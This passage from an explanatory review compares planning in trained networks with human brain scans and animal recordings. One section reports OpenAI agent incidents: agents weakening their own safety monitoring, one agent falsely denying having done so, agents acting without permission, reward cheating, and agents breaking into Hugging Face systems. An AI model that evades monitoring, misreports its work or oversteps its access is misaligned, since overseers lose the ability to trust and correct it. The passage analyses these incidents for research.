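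Planning and habit can therefore compete within one network, as they seem to in overtrained mice. The chess results are weaker evidence about goals, because this network always plays to win and has no input that could indicate that a draw is enough. The chess network also had a search procedure to imitate, whereas the Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone.

### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

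Companies now use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June. Many occurred in the company's own training, testing or coding work rather than in products that customers use.

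IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an agent that was asked for a list of large lakes, with a citation from a web browser. The agent found the correct answer with a short program, then uploaded its file to the internet, without asking the user, so that it could cite it. This looks strategic in a small way, since the agent created a way to meet a requirement. The report does not establish whether the agent was trying to satisfy the user, satisfy a grader or follow the instruction to the letter.

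On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases from earlier that month, both in internal coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them later told a user, wrongly, that it had not weakened the monitoring.

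The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has considered two explanations for this behaviour. The agents may have been overzealous in carrying out instructions, or they may tend to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that the company calls the milder possibility "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was developing tests.

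The explanations predict different behaviour. An over-persistent agent should weaken monitoring only when doing so seems to help with its task, and leave it alone when clearly told to. An agent with a tendency to evade monitoring should look for excuses to weaken it even when doing so doesn't help with its task. The false denial fits evasion better, but it could also have been a mistake about what the agent had done, or a learned habit of reporting success.

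### What case reports cannot settle

Nineteen cases do not give a rate without the total number of tasks. They would amount to about one task in 500 if they came from 10,000 comparable tasks, but about one in 500,000 if they came from 10 million. The published cases are also not a random sample, because OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online. Other cases may have gone unnoticed. In October, OpenAI added four incidents from June, three of which it had not learned of until August or September, Forlini reports.

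Causes are also hard to establish from individual cases. In one June incident, an agent that OpenAI called "highly persistent" downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that graders rewarded cheating in earlier training, which would make later cheating more likely. That is plausible given how the update rule works, but showing it would require evidence about what training reinforced.

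In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 93 percent of those that the agents discussed with one another.

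Many agents kept working after they had found the required answer because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. It did not, so the extra work could not improve their scores. This suggests that the agents were acting on a belief about the grader, not just repeating whatever had just been rewarded. Controlled tests of reward-seeking in o3 address the same question, but here nobody had varied the agents' belief to see whether their behaviour changed.

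Other details count against a single stable goal. Some agents dropped their own tasks for the group's, while others refused to take part. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Either a stable goal or a set of habits could explain this difference, as with the Claude model that cheated on benchmarks but behaved normally elsewhere.

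METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need enough access to run the same models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, and retrain models without parts of that data. Repeated runs would measure how often the behaviour occurs under stated conditions, and retraining could identify a cause. To test for a stable goal, investigators would also have to vary what the agent could gain from misbehaving and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

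## Game-playing networks compared with human brain scans

People who play a video game pursue goals and often plan a few moves ahead, and a scanner can record their brain activity as they play. Several research groups have compared such recordings with the activity of networks that process the same games. If reward training makes a network's activity more like a human player's, the network may have learned to represent the game similarly, though it does not necessarily share the player's goals.

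### How brain encoding works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 2 millimetres across, and measures all of them about every two seconds. The blood responds slowly, so the signal arrives several seconds after an event on the screen.

Researchers then compare the brain with a network as follows:

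1. People play a game in the scanner, and the experimenters save what appeared on the screen.
2. The experimenters run a network on the same frames and record the activity of its units. The network has no influence on the game.
3. They average the network's activity over the duration of each scan, and pair each scan with the activity from a few seconds earlier.
4. For each voxel, they fit a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces the voxel's signal. Because there are often more units than scans, they usually compress the activity first and penalise large weights.
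5. They use these weights to predict the signal in runs that they left out of the fitting. A regression with so many inputs can fit pure noise, so only these held-out predictions count.

Researchers score the predictions in two ways. The correlation r is 1 if the prediction and the recording rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the recording from its own mean. Suppose a voxel's signal is −1, 0 and 1 in three successive scans, and the regression predicts 1, 2 and 3. The prediction rises in step with the signal, so r is 1. But each value is 2 too high, so R² is 1 − 12/2 = −5, much worse than the 0 scored by predicting the mean every time. R² cannot exceed the square of r, so an r of 0.1 means that the network explains at most 1 percent of the variation in the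 signal.

Scores this low are common because fMRI recordings are noisy. Researchers often estimate the best possible score by presenting the same material repeatedly and checking how well the recordings agree. This does not work for games because each player soon sees something different. Csaba, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, found that on one level the typical player's sequence of moves was unique after four steps. Without an estimate of the best possible score, a higher score in one brain region than in another may only mean that the scanner records that region more clearly.

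A network can also predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. Pressing a button activates the motor cortex, and the activity of a network that plays well will often predict which button a person presses. Brain signals also drift during a session and differ between games. Experimenters can therefore add nuisance variables to the regression, such as button presses, the current level and the time, and credit the network only with what these do not explain. They can also use an untrained network as a baseline, because a network with random parameters still passes on much of the information on the screen and so can predict activity in visual areas without having learned anything.

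### An Atari network and a theory-building agent

In an early study of this kind, *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played the Atari games Pong, Enduro (a driving game) and Space Invaders. The networks were model-free deep Q-networks, each trained on one of the games without human data.

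The networks' activity predicted brain activity in motor areas and along a pathway from the visual areas at the back of the brain to the posterior parietal cortex, which helps guide movement. A simple classifier used the networks' activity to predict whether a person was moving left or right. It was correct 84 percent of the time in Enduro, 75 percent in Pong and 68 percent in Space Invaders, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

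To rule out simpler explanations, Cross and colleagues repeated the analysis with the players' movements, a compressed version of the pixels, a network that had learned to reconstruct the images, and a deep Q-network trained on one of the other games. The network trained on the game being played predicted brain activity best in all but one player. The comparisons did not include an untrained network as a baseline.

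Cross and colleagues also examined which of the network's units best predicted players' brain activity. In Enduro, a group of units that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors in every player. A group that detected the score display was among the worst in five of the six, although the score changes whenever the player earns reward. The sky in Enduro changes with the weather and the time of day, which hardly matters for steering. Posterior parietal areas tended to match units that responded little to these changes, while early visual areas did not. This suggests that the network and these parietal areas both keep the information that matters for choosing a move.

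The network matched the brain scans even though it played Pong better than the people scanned. It averaged 17.2 points, while Cross and colleagues report averages between −3.1 and 1.5 for the six people. An agent that moves at random averages about −20.6.

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, scanned 32 people while they learned games made of coloured squares. Unlike Pong, these games were unfamiliar, so the players had to discover which squares were dangerous, which they could push and how to win. Each person played nine one-minute levels of each of six games, so the recordings cover just under an hour of play per person.

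Tomov and colleagues compared human brain activity with an agent called EMPA. EMPA keeps a theory of the game, a set of hypotheses about what happens when objects touch, and plans by simulating moves under that theory. They found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents theories like EMPA's. When the theory changed, these representations briefly became stronger, and prefrontal and visual areas showed signs of the update. This supports the idea that people learn a model of a new game. It provides little evidence that reward training would produce such a model in a network, because EMPA's designers gave it a vocabulary of possible rules and a simulator to plan with.

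The reward-trained network in that study was also a weak baseline. Csaba and colleagues found seven programming errors in it, including one that limited its random exploration to two of its six possible actions. They corrected the errors and tuned the network separately for each game. In their analysis, EMPA's theories still predicted brain activity better than the network did in 19 of 23 regions, but the correlation (r) was below 0.01 for both.

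### One small network trained three ways

The networks in these studies differed in more than their training. To isolate the effect of training, Paugam and colleagues used a single network design with about 620,000 parameters and no recurrence in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (2026). Five people had each played *Super Mario Bros.* in a brain scanner for about 15 hours. One copy of the network learned to play from reward, which it received mainly for moving right and scoring points. Other copies learned to imitate the button presses of one of the players. Another learned to reproduce the activity of ResNet, a much larger network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The last copy was left untrained, with random parameters.

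Paugam and colleagues fitted regressions to runs from 20 levels of the game and tested them on other runs of the same levels. The reward-trained network predicted brain activity best, followed by the imitating networks, the vision network and the untrained network. This order was statistically significant for nearly every player and layer, but the differences were small. The untrained network explained about 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and a reviewer estimated that reward or imitation training added one or two percentage points. The original ResNet, with 60 million parameters, did not differ significantly from the untrained network.

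All the networks predicted much the same brain areas, although Paugam and colleagues had expected the networks that learned to act to match motor and attention areas better, and the vision network to match visual areas better. The brain maps depended far more on the player than on what the network had learned to do. Maps from two networks for the same player had an average correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for maps from two players with the same network.

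Deeper layers of the network also did not match later stages of the brain's visual processing. Cross and colleagues had found no clear progression either. But *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) reports some analogies to the brain's processing hierarchy in deep Q-networks that play arcade games, so whether such a correspondence appears may depend on the network's design.

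As training took the reward-trained network further in the game, its activity became better at predicting the players' brain activity. However, the fully trained network did not predict brain activity better on the levels where it played well. Its prediction scores tended to be higher on the same levels as the imitating networks' scores, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 across levels. Features of the levels, such as their appearance, probably determined much of the result.

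All predictions became much worse on two levels that the experimenters had kept out of both the networks' training and the regressions. The reward-trained network's predictions were the best on average, followed by the untrained network's. The vision network often did worse than predicting the mean.

### What the reviewers questioned

eLife published three reviews with the paper. One reviewer pointed out that the untrained network's predictions also failed on new levels, so training cannot have caused the failure. The regression may have overfitted the original levels. Another reviewer found the result puzzling, because a network with random parameters has not trained on any level and should treat them all alike. That reviewer suspected that the two new levels were unusual or the analysis was faulty. But the experimenters had fitted the regression to the other 20 levels, so it could work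 better on those levels even with inputs from an untrained network.

The same reviewer suggested that training may have helped so little because it ended too soon. The paper shows no full learning curves, and judging by its game scores, the reward-trained network may still have been improving. The paper also does not compare the network's scores with those of the human players. If the network was a poor player, its small advantage reveals little about what a skilled network would have in common with the brain.

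The people also kept learning in the scanner and had played the two held-out levels themselves, whereas the experimenters froze the networks before running them on the recorded games. A frozen network without recurrence cannot represent what a player has just discovered unless it is visible on the screen.

### Reasoning models and the same recordings

Paugam and colleagues conclude that small networks trained from scratch may not be reliable enough for comparisons with brain scans, and that researchers may need large pretrained models. A reviewer objected that ResNet, which is pretrained, did no better than the untrained network. Csaba and colleagues provide stronger support for Paugam and colleagues' suggestion. They used the games and recordings of Tomov and colleagues to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer.

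The models received each moment of the game as text listing the colour and position of every object, but not what the objects did. Their parameters did not change as they played, and they often learned new levels about as fast as people. In a game based on *Zelda*, people typically needed 62 steps for their first win on a level and the model DeepSeek V4-Pro needed 54, counting only levels that they won. The corrected deep Q-network needed 23,940 steps.

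To compare the networks with brain scans, Csaba and colleagues ran seven models on the games of 21 players. They controlled for button presses, game and level, and time, and tested the regressions on levels not used for fitting. In visual areas, the strongest models reached an r of about 0.07 to 0.10. The best reward-trained baseline, EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, stayed below 0.015. The gaps were smaller in frontal, parietal, motor and striatal regions, but still proportionally large.

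Qwen3.5-35B-A3B best predicted brain activity in every group of regions, though it was neither the largest model nor the best player. It has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. It predicted brain activity better than models with several times as many parameters, including DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion.

Three of the trained Qwen models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as their untrained copies. The untrained copies did about as well as the reward-trained baselines.

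The text given to the models lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and the position of objects affects activity in visual areas. This may help explain why models working from text predict those areas so well. The untrained copies received the same list, so training must have put that information into a form the regression could use. Csaba and colleagues attribute the models' advantage mostly to the broad knowledge they bring to a new game, whereas the reward-trained baselines had to learn each game from scratch.

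### Game state or planning

Csaba and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, based on how they recorded the activity and on three further tests. The match does not show that the models plan like people.

The researchers recorded each model's activity at the end of its input, before it had written anything, and the input contained no earlier reasoning. Shuffling the order of the recorded activity within an episode, a level or a game substantially reduced the scores, so the match depends on what is happening at each moment and not only on which game or level a person is playing.

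In another test, they changed how much the prompt explained. One version listed only the possible actions and the answer format, while another gave the true rules of the game. The scores hardly differed. If the match came from planning, the rules should have mattered, because a good plan depends on what the objects do. Finally, they cut the game history in the prompt to a half or a tenth of its length. The scores stayed about the same at a half and fell only slightly at a tenth, so the match also does not depend much on what a model could have learned from earlier play.

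However, this method left out most of the models' planning. When Csaba and colleagues turned off the written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 18 percent of levels instead of 65 percent. The brain comparison used the models' activity from before any written reasoning, so it could not have detected a similarity in that reasoning. The recorded activity may still have contained plans, because in the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a probe could partly predict a language model's next steps from its activity before it had reasoned. Csaba and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing the brain signal associated with active learning and planning. They suggest letting the models play for themselves, although a model's game would then soon diverge from the person's.

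### What action training changed

*Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from all 32 players and gave its models pictures instead of text. It mainly compared Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, with UI-TARS, which was trained further on operating computer interfaces and games. Both models have about 7 billion parameters.

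With no instructions in the prompt, the vision-language model reached an average r of 0.029 over the whole cortex and the action model reached 0.027, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for a deep Q-network. The two large models still scored higher than EMPA, at 0.021 and 0.020, when Oota and colleagues compressed each model's activity to eight numbers, the same number they used for EMPA.

The figure of 0.005 is very weak evidence about reward training because, for the deep Q-network, Oota and colleagues used only the proportions of the actions it chose, not the activity of its units. For EMPA, they also used summaries, such as a measure of surprise and whether it had made a new plan. The experiment by Csaba and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it used the internal activity of the reward-trained networks.

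Oota and colleagues then added a prompt asking for either the next action or a step-by-step analysis of the game. The average score rose to about 0.047 for the vision-language model and 0.045 for the action model. The gain was roughly twice as large in frontal, parietal and motor-planning areas as in early visual areas. Scrambled text and requests to describe the scene or its colours generally produced lower scores.

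This seems to conflict with Csaba and colleagues' finding that the prompt made little difference. But they changed only what the prompt said about the game and recorded activity before the model answered. Oota and colleagues changed the task and recorded activity at the end of the answer, so their recordings also reflect what the model had just written.

The two models had similar overall scores, so Oota and colleagues looked at what each prompt contributed. They fitted regressions to a model's activity under each prompt separately and under both together. For the action model, their figures imply a score of 0.055 with the action prompt, 0.038 with the reasoning prompt and 0.051 with both. The action prompt contributed 0.051 − 0.038 = 0.013, or about 26 percent of the joint score, and the reasoning prompt contributed 0.051 − 0.055 = −0.004. The negative value means that including activity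 from the reasoning prompt made the held-out predictions worse, which can happen when the extra activity contains little new information and gives the regression more noise to fit.

| Model | Action prompt, whole cortex | Reasoning prompt, whole cortex | Action prompt, supplementary motor area | Reasoning prompt, supplementary motor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 12.4% | 9.5% | 13% | 4% |
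| Action model | 25.6% | −8.2% | 34% | −14% |

The contrast was largest in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, and also appeared in prefrontal areas. Oota and colleagues conclude that action training reorganises what a model represents in ways that overall accuracy does not show. A second pair of models showed a similar pattern.

Oota and colleagues did not control for button presses, so part of the match in motor areas may come from the movements themselves. They say these results are not direct evidence of motor planning. The action model was also built on an older version of the vision-language model, so action training was not the only difference between the two models. In the supplementary motor area, the difference between the two models' gains from the reasoning prompt fell just short of statistical significance.

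Some details of the analysis are also unclear. Oota and colleagues describe the figures behind these percentages as R², but an R² of 0.05 requires an r of at least 0.22, and the average r was below 0.05, so the figures may be correlations instead. One appendix describes the models' activity as constant within each level, although the main method records new activity for every scan. If the activity was constant, the match could come solely from differences between levels, which Csaba and colleagues removed with a nuisance variable.

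Oota and colleagues also examined a model's activity while it was reasoning, which Csaba and colleagues had left out. In Qwen3.5, r was 0.012 for activity at the end of the written reasoning, 0.031 for activity at the end of the final answer, and 0.036 for activity averaged over the whole reasoning. The result depends heavily on where the activity is measured, and it doesn't clearly show that written reasoning makes a model's activity more like the brain's.

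### Comparing the results

The scores from these studies cannot be compared directly. The untrained *Super Mario* network's R² of 0.06 or 0.07 corresponds to an r of about 0.25 or more, over twice the best reasoning model's score, but this does not make it a better model of the brain. Paugam and colleagues had about 15 times as much data from each player, averaged the signal over larger patches of brain, and tested their main predictions on levels the regression had already seen. They also did not remove the effects of button presses or levels.

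The untrained baselines differ even more. In *Super Mario*, networks with random parameters predicted brain activity almost as well as trained ones, while untrained reasoning models predicted it far worse than trained ones. The form of the input probably explains part of this. A small network with random parameters that receives pixels preserves much of the picture, especially in its early layers, and the picture alone predicts a good deal of activity in visual areas. A language model receives a position as a string of digits and has to learn that column 12 is next to column 13.

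Both studies that used Tomov and colleagues' recordings found that large pretrained models predicted brain activity better than small networks trained on the games. For *Super Mario*, however, the pretrained ResNet did worse than the small reward-trained network. The large models' better results don't show that reward training makes networks less like the brain, because Csaba and colleagues compared networks that differed in size, design, input and training data all at once, and their reasoning models had also had reward training, typically on mathematics and programming. When Paugam and colleagues changed only the training, reward training gave slightly better predictions.

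None of these studies compared the same large model before and after reward training on a game. Such a comparison, using the same frames and nuisance variables for both versions, would show whether reward training changes the model's match to brain activity. It would also show whether any change occurs in the prefrontal areas where Tomov and colleagues found signs of a theory, or only in areas that respond to the screen and the buttons.

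## Trained networks compared with animal recordings and brain wiring

Electrodes in an animal's brain can record single neurons, which a brain scanner cannot, and they are fast enough to detect activity that represents a route before the animal sets off. Researchers can therefore compare how a trained network and a brain form plans. They can also compare how the two are wired by penalising long connections in the network, since long connections use more resources in the brain.

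### Planning with fixed connections

Much of this work builds on a 2018 theory by Jane Wang and colleagues about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals adapt when goals or rules change. They proposed that the region supports meta-learning, or learning to learn, because dopamine slowly trains its connections over many tasks. In their theory, the trained circuit then learns each new task quickly through changes in its activity alone, as a recurrent network with frozen parameters can.

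Researchers tested a reward-trained recurrent network on a two-step task used in human psychology experiments. Each of two first choices, A and B, usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other's. Suppose A leads to B's usual second stage and a reward follows. A learner that repeats rewarded choices would pick A again, while a learner with a model of the task would switch to B, which leads to that stage more reliably. The network switched, although a model-free algorithm had trained it and its parameters no longer changed. This looks like goal-directed choice, but the network had practised the same task many times and could have learned to switch after a rewarded rare transition as a rule.

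### An agent that chooses when to imagine a route

Wang's network had to act at every step, whereas people often pause before acting. In 2024, neuroscientists studied these pauses with a maze game and a recurrent network of 100 units. The maze was a 4 × 4 grid, and a player who left on one side came back on the opposite side. Each round lasted 20 seconds and had new walls and a new hidden goal. A player who found the goal jumped to a random square and had to return to the goal as many times as possible before the round ended.

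At each turn, the network could either move, which used up 400 milliseconds of the round, or imagine a route, which used up 120. Imagining works like this:

1. The network picks an action from its current policy, as if it were about to move.
2. A learned model of the maze predicts which square the action would lead to.
3. The network repeats this for up to eight actions, and stops early if it reaches the square where it expects the goal to be.
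4. The network then receives the list of imagined actions as an extra input, along with whether they reached the goal.

Imagining a route takes 0.3 times as long as making a move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time than that on average.

The researchers trained five copies of the network by policy gradients over 8 million rounds. They also trained the network to predict its next square and the goal's location, and it used these predictions as its model for imagining routes. The design therefore included the ability to imagine routes, and training taught the network when to do so and how to use the result. The Sokoban network had no such ability built in, so it had to develop its own way of planning.

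The trained networks imagined a route on about 30 percent of their turns. When the researchers forced a network to imagine more routes before it set off, it reached the goal in fewer steps, and the benefit kept growing up to at least 15 routes. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the results from the network, so it came mainly from the content of the routes rather than the extra computation. An imagined route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that route's first step, and one that missed the goal made it less likely. Performance fell when the researchers prevented the network from imagining routes, and also when they allowed the same number of imagined routes but shuffled their timing.

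The networks did all this with frozen parameters, in mazes that were mostly new to them. About 270 million combinations of walls and goals were possible, and training covered at most 3 percent of them.

### Human pauses and rat replay

The researchers had 94 people play the same game online. They estimated each person's thinking time before a move by subtracting the time that person needed to see the maze and press a key, which they measured in rounds that displayed the best path. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and when they had just jumped to a new square. The networks imagined more routes in the same situations.

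The researchers made the networks repeat each person's moves and recorded how likely the networks were to imagine a route at each point. This probability correlated with the person's thinking time (r = 0.19), but distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly (r = 0.27). Accounting for distance reduced the network's correlation to 0.07, which corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in thinking time. Most of the similarity therefore comes from people and networks both planning more when the goal is further away, which many other models of planning would also predict.

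The comparison with rats concerned the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at particular locations. When a rat stops, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they would if it were running a route through the maze. Neuroscientists call this replay, and some think it helps rats to plan.

The researchers reanalysed recordings from 37 sessions in which rats ran through a maze, with 187 to 333 neurons recorded at once. The walls and the "home" location, where the rat could repeatedly find a reward, changed between sessions. After each visit home, the rat had to find a reward at a randomly chosen "away" location. Replays just before a trip home resembled the networks' imagined routes in several ways:

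- Replayed routes crossed walls less often than chance would predict, and they passed through the home location more often than through other places.
- The first step of a replay matched the rat's next move more often if the replay reached home without crossing a wall. Before trips to an away location, which the rat could not know in advance, this made no significant difference.
- When a rat replayed at least three routes before setting off, the later ones were more likely to reach home. The rise from the first replay to the third was statistically significant, while the rise from the first to the second was not.

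The researchers could show that an imagined route changes a network's policy by giving the same network either a successful or an unsuccessful route and comparing what followed. They could not do this with the rats. A rat that had already decided to go home might replay routes home without the replay affecting its choice. The growing success of later replays is some evidence that replay improves the plan, but rats may also be less likely to replay again after a successful route, and this would affect which replays the researchers could count.

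Unlike people, the rats did not wait longer when home was further away. This may be because the task imposed a delay of 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward, so they lost little by taking time to think.

### A plan that the whole network settles into

Jensen, who worked on the network that imagines routes, later helped develop a theory of planning without imagining routes one by one. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit with a separate group of units for each future moment. One unit might be active when the agent expects to be on a certain square in three moves. All the groups are active together, so the network represents the whole route at once.

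An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. Jensen and colleagues call their network a spacetime attractor, because the pattern it settles into is a route through space and time. In the settled pattern, the activity of each unit satisfies

r_δ(i) ∝ e^(βR_δ(i)) × F × B

Here r_δ(i) is the activity of the unit for being at place i in δ moves, R_δ(i) is the reward available there at that moment, and β sets how strongly reward counts. F is the total activity, one move earlier, of the places that lead to i. B is the total activity, one move later, of the places that i leads to. The network scales the activity in each group to add up to 1. A place is therefore active in the plan if it is rewarding, can be reached from the previous step, and leads somewhere worthwhile.

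Suppose a mouse can step left to a crumb worth 0.5 or right to an empty square. The left square leads only to another empty square, while the right one leads to cheese worth 1. Let β be 2, and let both options start with equal activity at each step. After one full update, left has activity 0.73 and right has 0.27, because only the immediate rewards have had an effect. Meanwhile, the cheese's activity has risen to 0.88, which supports the right square in the next update. After that second update, left has 0.27 and right has 0.73. The real model changes its activity more gradually and would settle on the route to the cheese.

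The network's connections act as its map. Two units representing places at successive moments excite each other only if a single move leads from the first place to the second. Rewards arrive as inputs, so the network can adjust to new rewards without changing its connections. Each future moment has its own reward input, which matters when the best place to be depends on the time, as it does for someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for two hours later.

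Jensen and colleagues compared the spacetime attractor with two standard methods in small mazes. Temporal-difference learning, which stores one value for each place, succeeded only if the goal stayed in the same place across trials. A method that stores how often each place follows every other place could handle a new goal on every trial, but not a goal that moved during a trial. The spacetime attractor could handle both new goals and moving goals.

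### Networks that found the same solution

Jensen and colleagues built that network by hand. To test whether ordinary recurrent networks would learn the same method, they trained networks with 800 units and no built-in map. The hardest task used a 4 × 4 maze in which every square had a random reward between −1 and 1 at every moment. The network had to collect as much reward as possible in six moves and received information about the rewards only before the first.

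After training, simple decoders could predict the squares the agent would later visit from the network's activity before the agent moved, even when it was on a square left out of the decoders' training. Jensen and colleagues then looked at the connections between the activity patterns for successive moments. The strengths of these connections correlated with the layout of the network's own maze at 0.91, and with the layouts of other mazes at 0.72. The difference is more informative than the 0.91 alone, because all such mazes have a lot in common.

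An intervention in a maze with two good routes gave causal evidence. The experimenters stimulated the network's activity pattern for one square on the slightly worse route. Weak stimulation changed nothing, but strong stimulation switched the whole plan to that route, including the steps they had not stimulated. When the stimulation ended, the network went back to the better route.

Other networks, trained with new walls on every trial, did almost as well as networks trained in a single maze. They represented future moves between squares, and information about a wall suppressed the moves it blocked. A frozen network could therefore plan around a wall arrangement it had just been shown, which is part of what the tests of goal-directedness require.

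These results add to the work on Sokoban because the network had to develop its own map, whereas the best-studied Sokoban network has a memory laid out like the board. However, Jensen and colleagues trained their networks by supervised learning, to reproduce the moves of a perfect planner, rather than on reward. The experiment shows that a fairly small, general-purpose network can learn to plan by imitating good plans, but not that it can learn to plan from reward. Jensen and colleagues expect that reward training would give similar results but have not tested this. They chose supervised learning partly because it is more stable, and partly because they doubt that the cortex learns its representations from scratch through reward.

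### What the reviewers asked

In March 2026, the journal eLife published two reviews of the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer doubted that the network was an attractor, because it ran for few time steps given how slowly its units change. The other asked whether a plan would persist without constant input. Jensen and colleagues answered the second question for the handmade network in the final version, from October. When they switched off the reward input, the plan was replaced by activity spread around the starting point, so the plan is stable only while the input lasts.

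Both reviewers asked where the reward inputs come from, and one suspected that they already contain most of the plan. That seems too strong for the task with random rewards, because the inputs give the value of each square at each moment but not the best sequence of squares. Always taking the largest immediate reward does worse. But the reviewer is right that an animal has to work out future rewards somehow, and in the theory, other parts of the brain do this.

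This gap matters most for strategic behaviour, where future rewards depend on what others do. Jensen and colleagues suggest linking two spacetime attractors, one for the agent's plan and one for the plan it predicts another agent will follow, so that each plan supplies the other's reward input. They did not test this, or their proposal for handling a locked door that opens only after the agent has picked up a key.

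One reviewer argued that the advantage over other methods comes mainly from representing each moment separately, which those methods could also do, and Jensen and colleagues largely agreed. The reviewer also asked whether any network trained on fixed-length trials would develop similar structure. The networks that Jensen and colleagues trained on simpler tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably do so, which suggests that the task's demands matter.

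Another concern was that the plans were short. The main experiments tested plans of at most six moves on 16 squares. In a 10 × 10 maze, the handmade network reliably planned 15 moves and occasionally 30, but only when the network had no noise and the distance to the goal was known in advance.

### Predictions that await recordings

The theory predicts that once an animal has planned a route, a separate group of prefrontal neurons will represent each step. There is already some evidence for this. When mice or monkeys have to carry out a remembered sequence, different prefrontal neurons represent each of its steps at the same time. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes an experiment closer to planning, in which monkeys moved a cursor through a maze to a goal. Before the first movement, some prefrontal neurons were selective for a particular move at a particular step, such as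 right on the first or left on the second.

Jensen and colleagues make four other predictions, and say that existing data cannot test their theory explicitly:

- Stimulating the neurons for one future step should draw the animal towards the corresponding place, and it should arrive there at the corresponding time.
- The effective connections between groups of neurons for different steps should reflect the layout of the environment.
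- Different patterns of neurons should represent the future in environments with different layouts.
- The neurons that are active in an environment should have connections that match its layout.

The stimulation experiment would be the most informative about planning, because it would show whether the animal acts on the represented route.

*Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes a suitable task, a raised maze that experimenters can rearrange, with a signalled goal that changes on every trial. The mice mostly chose turns that shortened their path to the goal, and were less influenced by its straight-line direction. They showed knowledge of a new layout in their first session. These results are consistent with planning but do not prove it. In *Structured and flexible representations in medial-frontal cortex support goal-directed navigation*,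 Doohan, Jensen and colleagues (2026) link this kind of behaviour to activity in the medial frontal cortex.

### Sweeps ahead of the animal and the order of training

Justin Jude and Matthias Hennig compared a maze-trained network with the hippocampus in a 2020 paper. They first trained a recurrent network only to predict its next sensory input, and it developed activity that resembled that of place cells. They then trained it with rewards on a task in which an earlier cue determined the correct turn. At the choice point, the network's activity began to sweep ahead along the path to the reward, as hippocampal activity does in rodents on the same task. Some units also became selective for the cue or the choice.

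This is closer to reward training than the supervised networks are, although the network was trained on prediction first, which probably produced its map. An intervention like the one on the Sokoban network could show whether this network uses these sweeps to choose which way to turn.

Training history can matter as much as the training objective. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics in the medial entorhinal cortex*, trained recurrent networks on versions of a task that involves timing odours. They then trained mice on the same task in different sequences of stages to test predictions from the networks. They recorded from the mice's medial entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus and contains grid cells, whose appearance in trained networks is disputed. Networks and mice without well-structured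 early training developed rigid strategies, repeated the same errors and generalised less well than those with more balanced early training.

Unusually, the study started with a result from networks and then tested it in animals. It also bears on which behaviours training makes likely, because the same final task produced flexible or rigid behaviour depending on earlier training. But a strategy that generalises may still be a habit, and only a revaluation test after each kind of early training would show whether it is.

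### The cost of long connections

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues trained recurrent networks with a penalty on long connections. They assigned each of 100 units a position in an imaginary box and trained the networks to minimise

L = L_task + γ Σ |W_ij| D_ij C_ij

L_task measures errors on the task. W_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and D_ij is the distance between them. C_ij is their communicability, which measures how easily signals can pass between them along all routes, direct and indirect. The sum covers every connection, and γ sets the weight of this penalty relative to L_task. A connection four times as long as another with the same strength and communicability adds four times as much to the penalty. Training keeps the longer connection only if it reduces errors enough to outweigh its penalty.

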